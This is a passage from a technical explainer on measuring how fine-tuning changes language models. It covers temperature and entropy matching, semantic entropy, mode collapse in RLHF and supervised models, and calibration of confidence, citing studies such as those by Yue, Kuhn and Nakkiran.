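**Equal temperature** shows what a user would notice if the new model replaced the old one with the same settings. It doesn't control for sharpness, and the result depends on which temperature the evaluator picks. Yue and colleagues found that their base model's performance dropped above temperature 1, as its text became more random and less coherent, while the RLVR model's performance hardly changed. Comparing the models well above temperature 1 would therefore exaggerate the benefit of training. Yue and colleagues used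 0.6 for their main experiments because both models performed best there.

Each model should be tested at its own best temperature, so that a poor setting doesn't hold one of them back. The evaluator should find that temperature by trying the same range for both models on separate questions, since picking the highest score on the test itself rewards luck. The search also has to use the same measure as the test, because the best temperature for a single attempt may be too low for many attempts, which benefit from variety. Even at these settings, one model's output distribution may be much more peaked than the other's, which matters for any check that depends on the whole distribution.

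**Matched entropy** means adjusting one model's temperature until both models have the same average entropy. This controls for overall sharpness, but the two models can still have high entropy on different questions. Raising the fine-tuned model's temperature tests whether it does worse over many attempts because its answers have lost variety. Lowering the starting model's temperature instead tests whether the fine-tuned model does better on a single attempt because it is more certain.

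Top-p sampling, which many evaluators also use, can affect models as unequally as temperature does. It keeps only the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set share, such as 95 per cent. A peaked distribution may reach that share with one token, while a flatter one may need dozens. Evaluators should therefore state whether they measured entropy before or after this cut.

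### What matching entropy has shown

Yue and colleagues kept the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, at a temperature of 0.6 and raised the RLVR model's temperature on each test until the two models' entropies were about equal. On AMC23 this took a temperature of about 0.9, which raised the RLVR model's entropy from 0.22 to the base model's 0.47. Its pass@k results were slightly better than at 0.6 but still below the base model's. They conclude that lower entropy explains only part of the RLVR model's narrower coverage of problems. This is good evidence that the narrower coverage is not simply due to a loss of randomness, but it comes from one pair of models and doesn't show whether the base model would have matched the RLVR model's first-attempt accuracy at a lower temperature.

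Wang and colleagues made the opposite adjustment, sharpening the flatter of two models, but both were fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, SRP-SFT scored 54.6 per cent. LP-SFT, which keeps the model close to its starting probabilities for alternative tokens, scored 49.6 per cent. SRP-SFT also had lower entropy on held-out text, 0.80 against 0.94. Multiplying all of LP-SFT's token scores by 1.099, equivalent to a temperature of 0.91, removed the difference in entropy and raised its MATH-500 score to 52.0 per cent, closing 48 per cent of the gap. The same adjustment closed 45 per cent of the gap on coding tests.

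Wang and colleagues reasonably infer that the advantage of SRP-SFT is not just a by-product of sharper output. But sharpening alone reproduced almost half of that advantage and, judging by their scores from a second training run, closed 53 per cent of the coding gap in that run. They also matched entropy at temperature 1 on fixed text, then tested the models at 0.6 and 0.8 on text the models wrote themselves, where the two entropies may have differed. Matching entropy on the models' own answers, at the settings used for scoring, is safer.

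Two sets of outputs can have the same entropy but different distributions. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) had the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model continue short passages from its training data. At temperature 1, its continuations were less varied than the real ones, and their entropy matched only at a temperature of about 1.9. At that setting, precision, the share of output that fell within the estimated range of real continuations, was 0.930, compared with 1.000 for the real text. A separate language model also assigned the output a lower probability than the real text. Some of the added variety was therefore unlike the variety in real text. The same could happen to a fine-tuned model at a raised temperature, and its poor results would then partly reflect the higher temperature. The risk was probably small for Yue and colleagues,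 whose RLVR model performed steadily across temperatures and needed a temperature of only 0.9.

### When no temperature closes the gap

An evaluator can also try a wide range of temperatures on the original model to see whether any reproduces the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Baldelli and colleagues did this for all 12 of their models, using seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 and 36 prompts based on distributions kept out of training. No temperature made an original model match its fine-tuned version on both valid output and fit to the requested distribution. For the original Qwen3-14B, the error in the sampled numbers fell from 0.25 at temperature 1 to 0.21 at temperature 3, while the two fine-tuned versions had errors of 0.10 and 0.12. By temperature 3, no original model gave valid numbers more than 30 per cent of the time.

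Baldelli and colleagues then gave the original models an unrealistic advantage by choosing the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results. Both fine-tuned versions still had lower errors for all 12 models except the two smallest, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-3-1B-it. They explain that temperature can't move probability towards outputs the model ranks low.

This rules out a uniform change in sharpness for most of the models, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning changed their rankings. Training could make a model more certain at some tokens and less certain at others without changing any ranking, and no single temperature would reproduce that. This could also explain the part of the SRP-SFT advantage that remained after matching entropy. The task tests how well a model spreads its probability over random numbers, so it is more an example of the method than evidence about factual knowledge.

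Temperature may matter very little for factual recall once a model has been post-trained. Pan and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3.6-35B, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B at temperatures 0 and 1 with all other settings fixed. The share of questions that received full marks changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. If the starting model is already a similar chat model, the choice between 0 and 1 is unlikely to explain a five-point gain in recall. Pan and colleagues tested no base models, so a comparison that starts from one still needs its own temperature check.

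### Settings to report

- The exact name of both checkpoints, every training stage between them, and the number of training runs.
- The full prompt for each model, including the chat template, any worked examples and the reasoning mode.
- The maximum response length and the rule for ending a response.
- The marking script or judge, and the share of each model's responses that it could not read.
- The temperature, top-p and number of samples per question, with the method used to choose them.
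- Each model's entropy at those settings, and the text used to measure it.

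## Measuring how peaked the model has become

Fine-tuning can make a model's wording more predictable without making its answers less varied, or do the reverse. Anyone who reports a model's entropy therefore has to specify whether it was calculated over next tokens, final answers, or groups of responses with the same meaning.

### Entropy over tokens

Token entropy, $H_t$, is the entropy of the next-token probabilities at step $t$ of a response. The evaluator samples responses, computes $H_t$ at every position and averages the values. This takes few samples, since each response gives one value per token, but it requires the full list of probabilities, and many commercial services return only the top few.

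Average token entropy depends heavily on the length of the answer. Suppose a model gives each of two dates a probability of 0.5 and answers with the date alone, as a single token. Its average token entropy is 0.69 nats. If fine-tuning leaves those probabilities unchanged but makes the model put the date in a sentence with 19 other tokens, each predicted with probability 1, the average falls to 0.035 nats.

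Summing $H_t$ over a response avoids that problem, because the expected sum equals the entropy of the whole text. But the sum rises whenever the model varies its phrasing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) objects more generally that token probabilities mix uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to say it.

### Entropy over answers and meanings

For short answers, the evaluator can reduce each response to a standard form and count how often each answer appears, as in the example with Paris, Rome and Berlin. In mathematics, the standard form is usually the final number, without the reasoning before it. The answer entropy is the entropy of each answer's share of the responses.

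Whole sentences are harder to standardise. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping responses by meaning and taking the entropy of the groups, which they call semantic entropy. In their example a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Over the three strings the entropy is 0.943 nats. Over the two meanings, at 0.9 and 0.1, it is only 0.325. The difference is uncertainty about phrasing:

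$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{meaning})$$

The two terms on the right can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might say "Paris" 60 per cent of the time and "Rome" 40 per cent, always in the same words. Its semantic entropy and the entropy of its text are then both 0.67 nats. If fine-tuning raises "Paris" to 95 per cent but splits that probability evenly over five phrasings, semantic entropy falls to 0.20 nats while the entropy of the text rises to 1.73. Token and answer entropy can also diverge under RLVR.

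### How to group the responses

The procedure of Kuhn and colleagues, with a few additions for comparing two checkpoints, runs as follows:

1. Sample the same number of responses to each question from both models. Use temperature 1 and no top-p cut if the aim is to measure the models' own distributions.
2. Trim and screen the responses as for grading, and put refusals in a group of their own.
3. Attach the question to each response, since "Paris" on its own asserts nothing.
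4. Give pairs of responses to an entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one statement follows from another. Put two responses in the same group only if each follows from the other.
5. Compare each new response with one member of every existing group, and start a new group if none matches.
6. Compute the entropy of the group shares for each question, then the change between the two models question by question.

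Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples per question were often enough to predict which answers were right. Comparing two checkpoints can take more, because entropy computed from counts is too low on average, by roughly $(K-1)/2M$ nats for $K$ possible answers and $M$ samples. With five equally likely answers and ten samples, the shortfall is about 0.2 nats. The shortfall is larger for the model whose answers are more spread out, so small samples understate how much fine-tuning has narrowed the answers.

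When token probabilities are available, the evaluator can weight each group by the total probability of its responses, counting each distinct string once. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does this with length-adjusted probabilities and suggests counting the responses in each group for closed models. Kuhn and colleagues note that the length adjustment has little theoretical justification. Counts are safer for a before-and-after comparison because fine-tuning often changes response length.

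### Where grouping goes wrong

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 responses by hand and found that their classifier correctly judged whether responses meant the same thing 92.7 per cent of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5 per cent on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. Small error rates matter when a model is very peaked. If 16 responses all mean the same thing and the classifier wrongly separates one, the measured entropy is 0.23 nats instead of zero.

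When a test for entailment in both directions makes a mistake, it usually separates answers that belong together. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two accurate descriptions of heating ice, which the test separates because they present the facts in a different order. Extra correct detail can also cause a wrong split, so a model that has learned to elaborate during fine-tuning may seem to have more distinct answers than it does.

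Another method turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and groups the responses that are close. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses this method, which needs no entailment classifier. The method can wrongly group responses with different meanings, since two sentences that differ only in a date can lie very close together. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares grouping methods with human judgements. A language model judging entailment, a smaller entailment classifier and an embedding method all scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is perfect agreement, and none was clearly best.

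Kernel language entropy, which *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation* also covers, links each pair of responses instead of sorting them into firm groups. Each link has a strength of zero, one or two, the number of directions in which entailment holds, and the method computes an entropy from the whole network. This reduces the effect of one wrong judgement but doesn't correct it. Whatever the method, the evaluator should check some pairs from each model by hand.

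### The mode collapse claim and its correction

Much of the evidence that fine-tuning makes models more peaked comes from work on mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same output when many different outputs would be acceptable. An influential 2022 blog post described it in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the older model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Text-davinci-002 also gave almost identical replies when asked repeatedly whether bugs are real. Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed those replies, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense.

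The post attributed the mode collapse to RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* withdrew that explanation after it emerged that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. A reader's comment under the correction cites OpenAI's list of models, according to which text-davinci-002 was trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the top score. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was the RLHF model. The observations still stood, but as evidence about a different kind of training. Even that is uncertain, because the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models, some of which may have been trained with RLHF.

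Other researchers replied in 2023 after testing both models and code-davinci-002, the base model behind them. They measured the entropy of the number each model gave after several prompts, including two from the original post and two formatted like a computer session. The RLHF model did not collapse onto 97, and the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. They concluded that the link between RLHF and mode collapse was weaker than many people had assumed.

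Their evidence was also thin, since it came from a handful of prompts and an interface that showed only some of the probabilities. One reader objected that next-token entropy could miss the problem entirely, because a model that ends every story at a wedding party may still have many plausible options for each word.

### Locating the loss of variety

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF, so that they could measure the effect of RLHF separately. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1 and measured how much the summaries differed in their word sequences and embeddings, and whether they contradicted each other.

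RLHF substantially reduced the variety among summaries of the same post, and reduced the variety between summaries of different posts by less. Although its output was narrower, the RLHF model did better than the supervised one on kinds of text it had not trained on. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, point out that the same study found no meaningful difference in variety when the models followed general instructions.

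In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of output diversity through every released stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the outputs' embeddings, excluding any reasoning before the final response. The Think line is trained to reason before answering, the Instruct line answers directly, and the RL-Zero line goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

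| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 points | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The figures are percentages of the base model's variety. Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety the most in both of the longer lines, and reinforcement learning reduced it little in any of them. Karouzos and colleagues connect the steep drop in Think to its training data, about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two teacher models. Instruct used more varied sources, but its line also began from the Think model after its supervised stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, lower than the 1.0 that the base model's developers recommend, and the losses might differ in size at another setting.

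Variety in wording and variety in meaning also changed in opposite directions here. On a creative writing task, the score for variety in word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A measure based on vocabulary alone would have shown a large gain in variety.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On GSM8K, the base model was right 56 per cent of the time and Think 93 per cent, and a model that makes fewer errors gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using only correct outputs. About 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions and 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, but less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. An evaluator who skips this step could mistake the removal of errors for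 a harmful loss of variety.

### Why a divergence penalty does not preserve variety

RLHF penalises a model for moving away from its reference copy, which ought to protect the variety that the copy had. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out why the protection is so weak in the case of two possible responses. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers response $A$ to response $B$. The usual reward model assigns scores whose difference predicts that share, so

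$$r(A) - r(B) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Putting this into the exact solution for RLHF or DPO gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 80 per cent of raters prefer $A$, the odds are 4 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises them to the tenth power, which is about a million to one. If the reference model gave both responses equal probability, the new model gives $A$ 99.9999 per cent of the time. Even if the reference model gave $A$ only 1 per cent of the time, the new model would give it 99.99 per cent of the time. With equal starting probabilities, a 55 per cent majority becomes 88 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$ and practically 100 per cent at $\beta = 0.01$. Slocum and colleagues report that developers use values between 0.01 and 0.1. Only $\beta = 1$ would reproduce the raters' split, given equal starting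 probabilities.

They attribute the effect to the divergence penalty, which uses a single coefficient, $\beta$, to favor both spread in the new model's output and responses that are likely under the reference model. Lowering $\beta$ to give the reward more influence therefore also weakens the push for spread. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, weights the two terms separately.

For factual questions, then, a probability near 100 per cent may reflect little more than the majority view among raters and the choice of $\beta$. The amplification can still be useful. Raters disagree 37 per cent of the time in one common preference dataset, and Slocum and colleagues accept that much of this may be random error. If so, favouring the majority works like a vote. This improves accuracy when most raters recognise the right answer but reduces it when most share a misconception.

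The formula explains unequal rewards, but a right-or-wrong check gives every correct response the same reward, and in the ideal solution their relative probabilities stay as they were. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show how training can still favour one of them on the way. In a simplified model with no penalty, the probabilities of outcomes $i$ and $j$ change according to

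$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the amount by which the reward for $i$ exceeds the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong one has 0.2. With a reward of 1 for each correct answer, the average is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is then 0.10 minus 0.06, so the more common correct answer pulls ahead of an equally good rival.

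Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable even with equal rewards, but it depends on some answers earning lower rewards than others. If every possible answer earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the model would not change. The effect weakens as training eliminates the worse answers. A divergence penalty works against collapse, but it has to be strong enough to offset it.

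### Peaked on a different answer

A model can become more peaked without sharpening what it already preferred. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, tested this by asking models for a random whole number between 1 and $N$. Because the possible answers are few, their probabilities can be computed exactly:

$$P(n) = \sum_{s \in S_n} P(s \mid x)\, P(\text{end} \mid x, s)$$

$x$ is the prompt, and $S_n$ contains the written forms of $n$ that Ansari scored, with and without a leading space. The last factor is the probability that the model stops after the number. Without it, the probability of "1" would include responses that continue to "17". Dividing each number's probability by the total for all valid numbers gives the answer distribution without sampling or errors in grouping responses. The same method would work for multiple-choice questions or a short list of candidate dates.

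The tuned model had lower entropy in all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that gave usable answers. An even spread over the numbers up to 30 would have an entropy of 3.40 nats.

| Model | Entropy, base | Entropy, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 3.35 | 0.003 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.82 | 0.05 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 | 1.87 | 25 | 14 |
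| Qwen3-8B | 2.73 | 0.21 | 17 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 3.34 | 3.19 | 17 | 17 |

The most probable number changed after tuning in 12 of the 15 pairs. In some pairs the change means little, because the base model barely favoured any number. The OLMo-2-7B base model, for example, gave its top number a probability of 4.5 per cent, when an even spread would give each number 3.3 per cent. Qwen3-1.7B is a clearer case. Its base model gave 17 the highest probability, 17.8 per cent, but the tuned model gave 15 a probability of 99.3 per cent and almost never answered 17. Raising the base model's answer probabilities to a power above 1 could only have made 17 more dominant.

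Some of these changes may come from the prompts. The base models continued a pattern of two worked examples, while the tuned models received a chat prompt with "Answer: " already filled in. Without that prefilled text, the tuned Qwen3-1.7B ranked 12 above 15. The tuned Gemma-3-4B's top answer was 17 either way, so fine-tuning is a more convincing explanation for its change.

Ansari found both sharpening and re-ranking. When asked for a random number up to 30, the base models typically gave 1 about a third as often as a number from the middle of the range. Tuning sharpened this tendency until they almost never gave 1. Tuning also re-ranked the numbers by introducing a new avoidance of round ones. The base models gave 10 and 20 at 1.12 times their even share, while the typical tuned model gave them at only 0.06 times that share. Entropy fell in every pair, but none of these changes could have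 been a gain in factual knowledge, because a request for a random number has no correct answer.

### When fine-tuning restores variety

Fine-tuning doesn't always narrow a model. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with the people whose answers they were meant to imitate, using the probability that two independent answers to the same question match:

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

The probability that two randomly chosen answers match is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0.25 if four answers are equally common. Its inverse is the effective number of answers. Unlike entropy, this probability has a simple unbiased estimate, the share of pairs of sampled answers that agree. Dividing the model's probability by the human one gives a ratio above 1 if the model varies too little and below 1 if it varies too much.

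They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, all four came within 10 per cent of the human level on every survey. With programming solutions, two Qwen models began with too much variety and two Gemma models with too little, and all four moved towards the human level. However, small datasets could move a model away from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started near that level on a survey of American adults, but its ratio rose to 2.2 early in training before recovering.

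Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$, where $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ the model's. Training with log loss reduces exactly that divergence, so enough training on data that contain the full spread of human answers has to make the model's answers about as varied as people's. Most supervised fine-tuning supplies only one response per prompt, often from one or two teacher models, so a model that fits the data well gives a narrow range of answers. In the surveys, by contrast, a model that became less peaked had learned something true about how much people disagree.

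### What a fall in entropy says about knowledge

Entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which answers they belong to. A model that gives a 90 per cent probability to the right date has the same entropy as one that gives 90 per cent to a wrong date, as long as the other probabilities match. Low entropy therefore shows that a model will repeat itself, but you have to mark the answers to find out whether it is repeating a fact or an error.

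The size of the fall in entropy doesn't show how much a model has learned either. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares checkpoints after different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. Between the lightest and the middle one, token entropy fell from 0.281 to 0.184 and first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 9.7 to 15.2 per cent. Between the middle one and the heaviest, entropy fell by more, to 0.024, but accuracy rose only to 15.8 per cent. By then the loss on the training examples was close to zero, so the model had nearly memorised them.

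Peakedness can make a model's errors harder to correct by sampling more answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single greedy answer for every model they tested, because the most frequent answer was too often the misconception. A model is overconfident if the probability it gives such answers exceeds their accuracy.

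A narrow set of answers does not prove that the model has lost the others. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish what a model says by default from what it can say when asked. They trained three models towards one side of everyday value questions, such as individual choice against the interests of the group. The models soon took the trained side on nearly all new questions. They also became worse at arguing the other side on request, mainly because they stopped recognising which response belonged to that side. Further training on recognition alone restored much of this ability and left the default mostly in place, which suggests that the models had kept much of it but could not use it. For factual questions, the equivalent check is to ask a peaked model for its second and third candidate answers before concluding that it no longer has alternatives.

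Entropy is more informative when the evaluator groups questions by whether the starting model's top answer was right, and compares questions that began with similar entropy. If fine-tuning makes the model equally certain in both groups without changing its top answers, it has probably just sharpened the model's distribution. If the model becomes more certain mainly where it was already right, or replaces wrong answers with correct ones, it has gained some ability to distinguish the questions it originally got right from those it got wrong.

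## Checking whether confidence still matches accuracy

If fine-tuning only sharpens a calibrated model, its confidence rises while its top answers stay as accurate as before. Anyone can check for this gap between confidence and accuracy using a test with known answers, but developers seldom publish the result. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3. Evaluators therefore usually have to measure calibration themselves, after deciding what to count as confidence.

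### Three kinds of confidence

**Token probability** is simplest to use with multiple-choice questions. The evaluator gives the model the lettered options and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Some probability goes to tokens that aren't options, so the evaluator rescales each option's probability by dividing it by the total for all the options. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found that on a set of yes-or-no questions, Gemma-3-4B's raw probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance, while the rescaled probabilities separated them fairly well.

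Open questions have no list of options, so evaluators often show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call this measure P(True). Their base models typically gave values close to 50 per cent without worked examples in the prompt, and 20 examples improved calibration. Testing a base model without examples may therefore understate how well it can identify its own errors.

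**Agreement among samples** is the share of responses that give the most common answer, after grouping by meaning. Small samples inflate it. If a model is equally likely to give either of two dates, the date that comes up more often will make up, on average, 62 per cent of ten responses and 56 per cent of fifty. As with entropy, the distortion is larger for the model with more varied answers, so a small sample can hide overconfidence that fine-tuning added.

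**Stated confidence** is a percentage or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. Measuring it requires no access to the model's probabilities, and it is the only one of the three measures that ordinary users see. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) offer models seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and convert them to equally spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The three measures can differ widely. For example, a model might answer "Paris" in 60 of 100 samples and claim to be 95 per cent sure every time.

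### Scoring confidence

Expected calibration error and the Brier score work for all three, since both need only a confidence and a mark for each answer. Discrimination has its own standard measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

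$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Below 0.5, the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

An earlier example compared two models that each got 69 of 100 questions right. The model whose confidence varied had a calibration error of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.58. The model that gave 69 per cent confidence every time had a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5. The second model had a slightly better Brier score, at 0.214 against 0.222 (lower is better), because the score combines calibration with discrimination.

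Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, because it doesn't measure whether answers given with 90 per cent confidence are correct 90 per cent of the time. But AUROC is often more useful for telling learning from sharpening, because sharpening can ruin calibration while leaving the order of confidences nearly intact.

The order of questions by confidence can still change when there are more than two options. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.45 followed by five options at 0.11. The model is more confident on the first question, but a temperature of 0.5 reverses the order by raising its confidence to 0.51 on the first and 0.77 on the second. A small change in AUROC can therefore come from sharpening alone.

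Calibration errors from different papers are rarely comparable. Some evaluators score only the top answer, and others score every option. If a model gives its top answer 90 per cent, splits the rest evenly over three other options and is right 70 per cent of the time, its error is 0.20 for top answers but 0.10 over all four options. The error also depends on the number and width of the confidence bins, so the evaluator has to score both checkpoints in the same way and on the same questions.

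### Early evidence on RLHF

Much of the belief that RLHF harms calibration goes back to two results from 2022 and 2023. Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that their largest base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with visible lettered options, but a model that had been through RLHF looked badly miscalibrated. Raising that model's temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on all three test sets they tried. A temperature of 2.5 reduces 95 per cent confidence in one of two options to 76 per cent.

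The same temperature setting fixed the model's calibration on three different tests, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the model's probabilities and left the information in them intact. However, Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 in 2023, using part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The calibration error was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one. These figures cover all the answer options, so the error for top answers alone may have been larger. The plots show that post-training harmed calibration, but two checkpoints aren't enough to separate the effect of RLHF from that of any supervised training before it.

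Zhu and colleagues examined the training stages and disagreed with the usual account that RLHF is the main cause of miscalibration. According to a summary by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, they found that the main causes were instruction tuning and training on synthetic data, with RLHF playing a minor role.

RLHF itself could make a model overconfident through the reward model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that express high confidence, whether or not they are correct, so a model trained on those scores learns to sound sure. The study started from versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, which helps separate the effects of the two stages. Its finding is mainly about stated confidence, though, whereas the GPT-4 plots show the probabilities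 of answer letters. RLHF could make a model write "I am certain" more often without changing how its answers vary from sample to sample.

### Calibration of whole answers

In November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues ran the broadest test of agreement among samples, with more than 650 evaluations. They tested base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They included five worked examples in each prompt and asked the model to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after a chain of reasoning. For each question, they sampled 50 responses at temperature 1, measured how much the responses agreed, and checked whether the most common answer was right.

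Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. This included models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised models were much better calibrated. This is more direct evidence than the GPT-4 plots that preference training itself can harm calibration. However, it comes from a single lineage, and DPO is a different procedure from RLHF with a separate reward model.

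A formula makes their argument from log loss exact. Take all the questions on which the model's most common answer has probability $c$, and let $a$ be the share on which that answer is right. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the answer by $e^{\tau}$ and rescale. The average log loss changes by

$$\Delta(\tau) = -a\tau + \log\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right)$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this function is $c - a$. A negative $\tau$ therefore lowers the loss if the model is overconfident ($c > a$), and a positive $\tau$ lowers it if the model is underconfident ($c < a$). If $c = a$, no adjustment lowers the loss. In the earlier case of 70 per cent confidence and 60 per cent accuracy, the best adjustment lowers the loss by about 0.023 nats per question.

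Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition that a model can predict how its own final answers will be distributed. They trained small add-on networks for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict this distribution from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easy to predict were also well calibrated.

Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident in mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer among 50 samples was almost always right, yet it made up well under 100 per cent of them. If RLVR raises agreement from 60 to 95 per cent on problems where the most common answer was already right, calibration improves even though the training only sharpened the model's output distribution. Overconfidence is a sign of sharpening only if the starting model was calibrated on the same task, with the same style of answer.

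### Why supervised fine-tuning can also do harm

Instruction tuning can cause most of the damage to calibration even though it uses log loss, because log loss calibrates a model to its training text. When that text comes from a single teacher model, the more consistently the teacher gives an answer, the more confident the student becomes in it, even if the answer is wrong. This may be why synthetic data are particularly harmful.

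Overfitting to a small dataset is another possible cause of overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues observe that language model developers usually stop training before the loss on held-out text begins to rise, while image classifier developers often continue as long as accuracy improves and can end up with overconfident models.

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks, including questions about whether its own answers were correct. They used the same data to train three versions, one each with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at each question. For classification tasks, they measured confidence using the probabilities of the options. For the other tasks, they used P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct.

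| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their averages only partly support this. Calibration error fell under both methods, and AUROC fell only under DPO, by 0.021. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy, which is plausible. If a model is always completely certain, its calibration error is one minus its accuracy, so a gain in accuracy lowers the error by the same amount without any change in confidence. GRPO raised accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered the error by 0.028, close to the 0.024 expected for such a model.

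The starting model had also been through GRPO before the experiment. The results therefore show that supervised fine-tuning can correct a model's overconfidence, and that more reinforcement learning mostly doesn't. They don't show how a calibrated model becomes overconfident. The correction may not carry over to other tasks, because the supervised training covered the same tasks as the test.

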